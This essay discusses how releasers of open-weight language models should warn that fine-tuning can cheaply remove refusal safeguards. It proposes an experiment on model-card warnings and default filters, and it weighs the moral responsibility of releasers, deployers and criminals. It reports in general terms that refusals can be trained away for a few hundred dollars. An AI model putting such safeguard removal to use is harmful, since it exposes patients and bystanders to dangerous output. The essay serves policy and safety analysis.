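Frantz found that numbered lists made no significant difference, while Wogalter and colleagues cite a study in which outlines produced more compliance than paragraphs. The format probably matters less than the position of the warning.

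The rewritten warning leaves out that strangers can deliberately train the refusals away. That fact still belongs in the card, but a clinic can't do anything about a stranger's copy, and readers who see warnings they can't act on learn to skip warnings. It would be useful to tell deployers, beside the download link, to get the model from the releaser's own page, because someone else's upload may already have lost its refusals.

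Before publishing this text, a releaser also has to fine-tune the model on harmless data, measure the filter and write a short test script. A small releaser without the resources for this could still write the first sentence, name a public filter such as Llama Guard and state that it hasn't tested the combination.

### An experiment to test the warning

Wogalter and colleagues observe that very few warnings in use have been tested. An easy first step is to show a draft to ten or twenty developers and ask them what could go wrong and what they would do. The American standard for safety symbols requires that 85% of people understand a symbol, and a releaser could set the same target for its warning.

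Understanding is only one stage, though, and people may not do what they say they intend to do. A proper experiment would give each developer three hours for a realistic job, building an appointment chatbot for a clinic from a downloadable model, including fine-tuning it on a supplied set of letters. The researchers would say the study was about how quickly people can build chatbots, much as Frantz told his students that he was interested in music, and explain the real purpose afterwards.

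They would assign participants at random to one of four model cards:

| Card | Warning | Position | Sample code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "May generate harmful content" | Limitations section | No filter |
| B | Rewritten | Limitations section | No filter |
| C | Rewritten | Above the fine-tuning code | No filter |
| D | "May generate harmful content" | Limitations section | Filter already switched on |

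Every card would link to the same filter and refusal test. Comparing cards A and B would show the effect of the wording, and comparing B and C would show the effect of the position. Card D would show whether a releaser could achieve more by changing the code than by improving the text. Andrews notes that warnings can't compensate for flaws in a product's design, and a sample program that runs without a filter is arguably such a flaw.

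The main result would be whether each finished chatbot had a working filter. The researchers would also send each chatbot 100 dangerous requests, count how many it answered, and check whether the participant had repeated the refusal test after fine-tuning. Screen recordings would show who scrolled past the warning, and a short questionnaire at the end would show who remembered, understood and believed it. The researchers could then see at which stage each version failed.

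The number of participants needed depends on the expected size of the effect. If 20% of the developers with card A install a filter and a better card raises that to 36%, the researchers need about 120 people per card for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing four cards would then take 480 people and cost about $86,000 if each worked three hours at $60 an hour. If the true increase is only from 20% to 23%, the experiment needs about 2,700 people per card. The 15.7% gain that Cox and colleagues found could be read as percentage points, which gives the larger increase, or as a relative gain, which gives the smaller one, so a small pilot should come first.

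The researchers should recruit hobbyists, web developers and machine-learning engineers, and record their experience. This would test Chae and colleagues' reply. If they are right, the engineers should do well even with card A.

A laboratory experiment can't reproduce the pressures of a real clinic, where the developer has other work and a manager who wants the chatbot soon. Hugging Face could run a larger and more realistic experiment by showing different warnings at random on a model's page and counting how many people who download the model also download the filter. Some people may download the filter without running it, but downloading it is much closer to safe behaviour than downloading the model.

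If card D does better than B and C, releasers should put most of their effort into the sample code and keep the written warning for people who change the code or start without it.

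## What a releaser still owes after disclosing

Suppose a releaser puts a clear warning directly above the fine-tuning code and offers a filter that takes one line to install. A clinic's developer reads the warning but skips the filter, and the clinic's chatbot later recommends a dangerous dose to a patient. The clinic has clearly done wrong. It is harder to say whether the releaser has done everything it owed, and the answer doesn't depend on who would have to pay compensation in court. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse moral responsibility with legal liability and so overlook answerability, roughly the duty to explain what one did and why.

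### The case that a warning is enough

The best argument for the releaser is that adults should be free to make their own informed choices. A developer who has read that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and that a filter is available, can install the filter, choose another model or accept the risk. If she accepts the risk and things go badly, she has no complaint against the releaser who warned her. The legal maxim is *volenti non fit iniuria*, meaning that a willing person suffers no wrong.

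A separate argument about deliberate misuse comes from the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They held that if one person creates a situation and another freely, deliberately and knowingly exploits it, the first is normally not responsible, provided the two aren't working together. Lawyers call the second person's act a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article in the Cambridge Law Journal, describes how the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, endorsed the principle in the case of a drug user who died after injecting himself. The supplier had not pressured him, so the court treated the injection as the user's own act. A releaser likewise doesn't pressure anyone to remove a model's safeguards.

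In *Causation in the Law* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005), Honoré gives a non-legal reason for the principle. If people were responsible for everything that wouldn't have happened without them, nobody's successes or failures would be their own. A student's exam result would belong equally to the student's parents, teachers, doctor and whoever paid the grant. By the same reasoning, a company that shared the blame for every crime committed with its model could also claim some credit for every diagnosis a clinic got right with it, and few people would accept that claim.

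Disclosure strengthens this defence, which works only if the later person was informed. A clinic that believes the model's refusals are permanent hasn't knowingly taken a risk, so a releaser can't use the argument against it without having warned it. If the argument is right, a good warning rightly moves responsibility to the deployer.

### Signs, fences and covered trucks

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon tested this idea on an example in *The Significance of Choice* (1988). Town officials have to move hazardous waste from an illegal dump near some houses, because it would otherwise seep into the water supply. Digging it up will release chemicals that damage the lungs of unusually sensitive people. The officials choose a remote new site, fence off both sites, put up large warning signs and do the work when few people are about. They wet the waste and carry it in covered trucks. They use newspapers,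 mailings, radio, television and loudspeaker trucks to tell everyone to stay indoors.

Some people still breathe the chemicals. One man never hears the warnings and goes for his usual walk. A woman hears them, gets curious, sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence. Another man hears them but forgets, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by.

Most people feel that the woman has no complaint because she chose to go. Scanlon calls this the Forfeiture View, on which someone who knowingly passes up a safe option gives up the right to object to the result. He rejects it as a basic principle. He thinks a warning is valuable because it gives people some control over a risk, and that it is one protection among several. The officials acted well if their precautions together put each person in a good enough position. Under the Forfeiture View, the man who forgot didn't give up his right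 to object, because he never decided to take the risk. Scanlon thinks he still can't complain if the officials did enough to protect and warn him.

If the officials had only put up signs, the woman's visit would have been just as voluntary, but they would not have done enough.

A model card is like the warning signs in Scanlon's hazardous waste example. Refusal training and a filter in the sample code are more like the fence, since they stop people who aren't determined to get past them. Removing dangerous text before training is like wetting the waste, because it reduces the hazard whether or not anyone reads a sign. In a later lecture, Scanlon distinguishes precautions that discourage people from entering the danger area from those that protect people who stay out, whom a model card cannot protect.

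Scanlon holds that the duty to protect others has limits, because people want control over their own risks, don't want others supervising their choices, and don't want to bear unlimited burdens for other people's safety. A releaser may therefore leave some precautions to the clinic.

Scanlon's *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013) discusses someone who clicks "Agree" on software terms without reading them. He argues that it matters more whether the person had a fair chance to understand what they were accepting than whether they actually had it in mind. The stakes also matter, as does the burden on others of letting people escape what they signed. A clinic's developer who scrolled past a prominent warning therefore can't plead that she never meant to take the risk. But a releaser can't rely on a sentence deep inside a technical report to warn of a danger that could kill a patient.

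The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve objects that Scanlon excuses the officials too easily. In *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* (2007), he points out that planners can often predict how people will respond to a warning, and he imagines the officials choosing between two campaigns. A standard warning would reach everybody, but it would make one curious person go and look. A more vivid warning would keep her away, but it costs more, so it would miss one man, who would go for his walk uninformed. The officials don't know who these two people are.

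Voorhoeve thinks they should protect the walker first, since he can't avoid the harm by choosing well. Scanlon would agree, on the grounds that people in general have reason to want warnings. Voorhoeve replies that this does nothing for the curious woman, whom the warning only tempted. He would judge people's options by the results they could reach and by how well placed they are to reach the good ones, given how they tend to choose.

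A releaser that has tested its warning can also predict how many clinics will follow it. If a good warning gets 36 clinics in 100 to install a filter, the releaser knows on the day of release that the other 64 won't, so it can't count the warning as full protection for all 100. Under Voorhoeve's ranking, a releaser with a limited budget should protect patients, who can't choose, before it improves the wording for developers, who can.

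### People who never saw the warning

In Scanlon's example, the officials warn the same people who might breathe the chemicals. With an open-weight model, the releaser warns the clinic, but the patient gets the bad advice. The patient didn't consent to that risk, so the maxim that a willing person isn't wronged doesn't apply to him. The developer can waive only her own complaint against the releaser, not the patient's.

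A releaser can fairly warn deployers instead of users and rely on the deployers to protect users, as drug companies do with doctors and patients, when the deployers are trained, belong to a profession that can discipline them and know who their users are. Some clinics come close to meeting these conditions, but a hobbyist who puts a companion chatbot online for lonely teenagers doesn't, and a releaser who publishes weights to the whole world can't tell the two apart.

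### Protections left out

A warning doesn't excuse leaving out a protection that the releaser could easily have provided. For example, a releaser might own a good filter but only write "we recommend adding a filter" above sample code that runs without one. Its staff could switch the filter on in the sample code in perhaps an hour. Anyone who wanted the unfiltered model could delete that line of code, so nobody would lose the freedom that open weights give them.

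A safeguard can prevent harm even if people are able to remove it. A developer who copies the sample code and never thinks about filters will leave it in place, and she is the person most likely to harm a patient by accident. Openly untuned releases such as Mistral's leave her without that protection, however honest the notice.

How much a releaser must do depends on the cost. A default filter costs almost nothing. Filtering the training data is more expensive, and the releaser has to plan it before pretraining, so a small group that fine-tunes somebody else's base model can't do it. The group can still pass on the original warning and retest the refusals. A company that spends millions of dollars on training has a much weaker excuse for not filtering its data.

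### What a releaser expected

A releaser that warns of misuse also shows that it expected misuse. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued, against Hart and Honoré, that the more expectable a later person's act is, the less it breaks the earlier person's connection to the harm, even if the act is voluntary. People have uploaded thousands of models with their safeguards removed, so a releaser can expect someone to do the same to its model.

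Feinberg's approach partly favors releasers, though. As *Novus Actus and Beyond* explains, he also asked how strongly the earlier person prompted the act. If a slight, ordinary stimulus was enough, most of the explanation lies in the person who acted. An extortionist brings his own motive and looks for a tool, and the releaser did not prompt him. The article adds that intention matters, because courts hold people responsible for results they set out to cause, even when those results come about in a bizarre way. Ordinary releasers don't set out to help extortionists. A releaser who expects misuse therefore still bears some responsibility, but much less than the criminal.

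Foreseeing harm also isn't a fault in itself. Car makers foresee crashes and still sell cars. But anyone who can foresee a harm has to weigh it against the reasons for acting. A releaser that expected misuse therefore owes people an explanation of why it released the model anyway.

A releaser would owe that account even if it had disclosed nothing. Anyone who publishes weights in 2026 knows, or could easily learn, that users can remove refusals, so a releaser can foresee the same misuse whether or not it discloses the risk. But a company that has seen its model answer 95% of dangerous requests after $200 of fine-tuning can no longer say it thought the safeguards were strong, which gives companies a reason not to run such tests.

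### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a government decision, it is hard to hold any of them responsible. People usually blame whoever is at the top or everyone together, and Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person contributed and whether they acted willingly.

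The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996 and identified four barriers to accountability, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) restate. The table gives an invented sentence for each barrier to show how it could appear in the documentation of an open-weight model.

| Barrier | What happens | How it could sound in a model's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Many people cause an outcome, so it is hard to blame any of them | "Deployers are responsible for their own applications." |
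| Bugs | Developers treat errors as unavoidable | "Like all language models, it may produce harmful content." |
| Computer as scapegoat | People blame the computer as if it could be at fault | "In rare cases the model may choose to ignore its instructions." |
| Ownership without liability | A company owns software but doesn't answer for it | "We provide the weights as they are, without any warranty." |

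All four sentences could be true. They become a problem when the releaser offers them in place of an explanation.

Blame can't be split like compensation, where a clinic that pays 80% leaves the releaser with 20%. If it could, a releaser could reduce its own blame by attracting more careless deployers. Honoré describes two contractors who independently fail to deliver essential supplies on time. Either failure alone would have held up the building, so each contractor can truthfully say that the delay would have happened anyway, yet we hold both responsible. The releaser and the clinic don't even have that excuse, because the filter would probably have stopped the dangerous answer if either of them had switched it on.

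Honoré also gives the example of an employer who has to answer for harm done by an employee. The employer's responsibility may replace the employee's or add to it. Similarly, when an attacker's victim dies after negligent hospital treatment, the courts can hold the attacker responsible for the death without clearing the doctor.

A clear warning lowers the releaser's blame because it helps the people who read it. The clinic's carelessness doesn't lower that blame any further.

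### Advisers and coin jars

Disclosure may also change how the person making it behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) reports an experiment on advisers with a conflict of interest. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same name describes the experiment in more detail.

They recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and had them work on six jars of coins, each worth between $10 and $27. Some were estimators, who saw each jar from about three feet away for ten seconds and earned up to $5 for guessing its value accurately. The others were advisers, who could examine the jar closely and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. One group of advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The other two groups earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the researchers told estimators about this conflict of interest in only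 one of those two groups.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
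| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimators knew about the conflict. The disclosure made the estimators trust the advice less, but they discounted it by only about $2.50 more, while the advice rose by $4.00. The estimators' errors grew. They also earned less and the advisers earned more, although the differences in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

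Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Some advisers expected to be doubted and exaggerated to make up for it. Others may have felt that misleading an estimator was acceptable once the estimator had been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

The study was flawed because the students tended to guess too low, so inflated advice sometimes moved them closer to the truth. Cain describes a second experiment that avoided this problem. In it, 261 people estimated the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, and each kept the same adviser for four rounds. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 on average, compared with $255,394 for those who had to disclose it and about $204,500 for those paid for accuracy. The effect on the advice therefore appeared again with a different task and with pairs who could learn about each other.

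The exaggeration only partly carries over to model releases, because the students disclosed a motive, whereas a releaser discloses a hazard in its product. The nearest equivalent is a releaser that admits its safeguards are removable and then exaggerates the model's refusal scores or benefits to keep people downloading it. Outsiders can rerun refusal tests on a public model, so exaggerated refusal scores are easier to catch than a wrong guess about a jar.

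Moral licensing is the more worrying mechanism. A company that has written "users can remove these safeguards" may feel freer to spend less on them, skip a test or publish a more dangerous model, because it has warned everyone. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) tested both mechanisms and found that either can lead advisers to give more biased advice. Nobody has run a comparable study on AI developers.

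Other research is divided on how serious the problem is outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker's *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) acknowledges that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may lessen it, but argues that the experiments in which disclosure works best are unrealistic because they make it unusually obvious that the adviser is lying. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, which uses a version of the coin-jar experiment with reputations at stake, finds that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Releasers compete for downloads, but mostly on capability and price.

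The few companies that have disclosed plainly don't seem to have become careless. Mistral's chat models refused far more requests in 2026 than in 2023, and it has since released filters. OpenAI, which gives the bluntest warning about safeguard removal, also published the most detailed worst-case test. These cases don't rule out that disclosure makes companies less careful, because a company that cares about safety may both disclose more and do more to reduce risk. Following several releasers over time would better show whether their testing and filtering shrink as their warnings grow.

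Loewenstein, Cain and Sah's *The Limits of Transparency* observes that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. Disclosure is popular partly because it lets everyone carry on as before, which is also a reason to be suspicious of it. Writing a paragraph about removable safeguards is much easier than building a safeguard that is hard to remove, and if regulators or customers settle for the paragraph, releasers have little reason to work on the safeguard.

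### The incentive not to look

Suppose two companies release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards. One spends $1,000 attacking its own model and reports in its model card that, after $200 of fine-tuning, the model answered 95% of dangerous requests. The other runs no test and writes that it is not aware of any serious weakness. A clinic comparing the two cards would probably choose the untested model. Critics could also quote the 95% figure against the company that ran the test and cite its card as proof that it knew about the weakness.

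Cain reports a similar pattern among advisers. Where disclosure might work, requiring it can lead people to avoid whatever triggers the requirement, even when avoiding it is costly. A releaser can avoid it by not testing, which saves the price of the test.

Ignorance is a poor moral excuse for anyone who chose it. A pharmacist who never checks expiry dates can't excuse selling expired medicine by saying she didn't know. The excuse gets weaker as the possible harm gets more serious and the check gets cheaper. An attack that removes refusals can cost less than a few hundred dollars, so almost any organisation that can train a model can afford to try one. But only companies near the frontier can be blamed for not running a worst-case study on OpenAI's scale.

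With this reply we know whom to blame, but the incentive is unchanged. Readers can change it if they all assume that a model with no reported tampering test will answer any harmful request after $20 of fine-tuning. A company then has something to gain from testing, because even a report that its model answers 95% of harmful requests after $200 of fine-tuning looks better than no report. The assumption is reasonable, since almost every refusal safeguard that outsiders have tested has been removed for little money.

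Anyone can attack a public model, so outsiders may expose risks that the releaser didn't look for, but by then it is too late to keep the weights back. When an outside researcher published answers from Mistral's model, people had already downloaded the weights. Outside testing can still embarrass the releaser, and it may make the next release better.

A releaser can truthfully report a weak test, so the safest rule for non-specialists is to give a releaser more credit for reporting a bad result from a strong attack than for reporting a good result from a weak one.

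### The benefits of openness

Releasers can reply that all these arguments dwell on harm. Tse and colleagues describe the benefits of open weights. Security teams can inspect and adapt an open model on their own machines and respond to attacks without depending on a few providers. Outside auditors can check what a developer says about its model. Open weights also spread the power to build and govern AI beyond a few companies and countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that such benefits may outweigh the added risk.

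The benefits of openness may well justify publishing the weights of most models, but they mainly bear on whether to publish at all. In Scanlon's example, clean drinking water justified digging up the waste but would not have justified leaving the trucks uncovered. Similarly, the benefits of an open model can justify publishing its weights without justifying sample code that has no filter. A security team loses nothing if the filter is on by default, so including it doesn't reduce those benefits.

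Scanlon also wants officials to be able to justify a policy to each person it affects, on grounds that the person couldn't reasonably reject. Telling an injured patient that open models have helped millions of others isn't enough. A more convincing justification would be that the release helped many people, possibly including him, and that the releaser took every inexpensive precaution against what happened.

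The argument that a release adds little marginal risk also bears mainly on whether to publish, and it is weaker once someone has been harmed. The criminal used this model, even if he could have downloaded an equally capable one. Pointing to the alternatives is like a contractor excusing a late delivery because other suppliers were late too. The argument also doesn't justify leaving out a filter because a rival left out theirs.

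### A clinic that skipped the filter

The clinic in the opening example is responsible for the dangerous dose because its developer knew about the risk and could have removed most of it with one line of code. The clinic would be just as responsible if she had read the warning and then forgotten it, for the same reason as the man in the yard. The patient can hold the clinic to account without knowing what an open-weight model is.

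Whether the releaser did enough depends on what it provided besides the warning. At the least, the sample code should have run with the filter on, and the download should have included a refusal test that one person can run in a few minutes. If the releaser did both and the developer deliberately deleted the filter, the releaser bears little blame. If it only recommended "appropriate safeguards", it shares the blame, even though the clinic was careless too.

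After the harm, the releaser owes attention to the clinic's patients and to other deployers. If one developer skipped the filter after reading the warning, others probably did too, so the releaser should find out why. The filter may have slowed the chatbot down or blocked questions about ordinary medicines. If the model itself is at fault, the releaser should publish a corrected version and tell the people who have the old one. Deployers may not switch, but they are more likely to if the releaser offers a mailing list on the download page and keeps the new version compatible with code written for the old one.

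The releaser doesn't owe the clinic supervision. The clinic chose open weights partly so it could run the model on its own machines, and it would lose that benefit if the releaser insisted on monitoring the clinic's conversations with patients.

### A criminal who retrained the model

Suppose someone spends $200 training the refusals away and uses the model to write ransomware that locks a small accounting firm's computers. Hart and Honoré's principle fits him very well, and he is to blame for the extortion, because he acted freely, knew what he was doing, and meant to exploit what the releaser had published.

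The warning in the model card makes almost no difference to the releaser's position, because a warning protects people who want to avoid a harm and the extortionist wanted to cause one. It would be strange for the releaser to say in its defence that it had told him the refusals were removable. Its defence has to rest on what it did before it published the weights. If it tested a copy with the refusals removed, tried to make that copy better at attacks, and found that it added little to existing tools, then it took a reasonable risk that went badly. If the model was the strongest available at writing malware and the releaser never checked, then the releaser also did wrong, even though the criminal is much guiltier.

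A releaser's obligations before release therefore grow with its model's capabilities. For a small model with little dangerous knowledge, modest testing and an honest model card are probably enough. For a model close to the frontier, the releaser should make a serious worst-case estimate, remove dangerous text from the training data where this works, and stage the release to give defenders time. Sometimes it should not release the weights.

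After someone misuses a copy of the model, the releaser can't recall it, but it can tell investigators what it knows about the model's output and report copies with the safeguards removed to the platforms that host them. Tse and colleagues describe fingerprints that let researchers trace a modified model back to the original. Skilled people can defeat these fingerprints, but few criminals will try if they don't know the fingerprints are there. The releaser can also share the incident with other developers and consider it when next deciding whether to release a model, since a company whose last model was used for extortion can't treat another case as a remote possibility.

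### A bystander harmed by either

The clinic's patient and the owner of the accounting firm have the strongest claims. They never saw the model card, didn't choose the risk and gained nothing from it. Someone else's choice can't weaken their claims, whether it was the developer's informed choice in the patient's case or the criminal's free choice in the firm's.

The releaser therefore owes the patient and the firm protection that works even if nobody reads the documentation. For the patient, this is mostly the default filter, while for the firm it is testing and time for defenders to prepare. Voorhoeve's ranking applies here, so a releaser that can afford only one more measure should usually spend the money on people in their position before improving the model card's text.

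Releasers also owe an answer to people harmed by products that use their model. Most contact details in model documentation are for developers. A releaser could add a page where anyone can report harm from a product that seems to use its model, and commit to replying with the version involved, what its own tests had shown and why it published the model. A volunteer could do the same with just an email address. These replies would restore some of the answerability that Nissenbaum saw being lost when many people contribute to a system. The releaser often won't be able to confirm that its model was responsible, and it should then say so and direct the person to the clinic or the police.

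It is less clear whether the releaser owes money. If it took reasonable precautions, it has done nothing that calls for punishment. But Honoré describes a ground of responsibility that doesn't depend on fault. An employer may have to answer for an employee's mistakes because it bears the risk of the business, and some people would extend this to companies that profit from open models through hosting or paid fine-tuning. Such companies could pay into a common fund for people who were harmed and can't find or sue whoever misused the model. This is much harder to apply to a university group that earns nothing from its release, and a large bill could stop it from publishing useful models. It would be fairer to base contributions on each releaser's income from its open models, so the university group would pay little or nothing.
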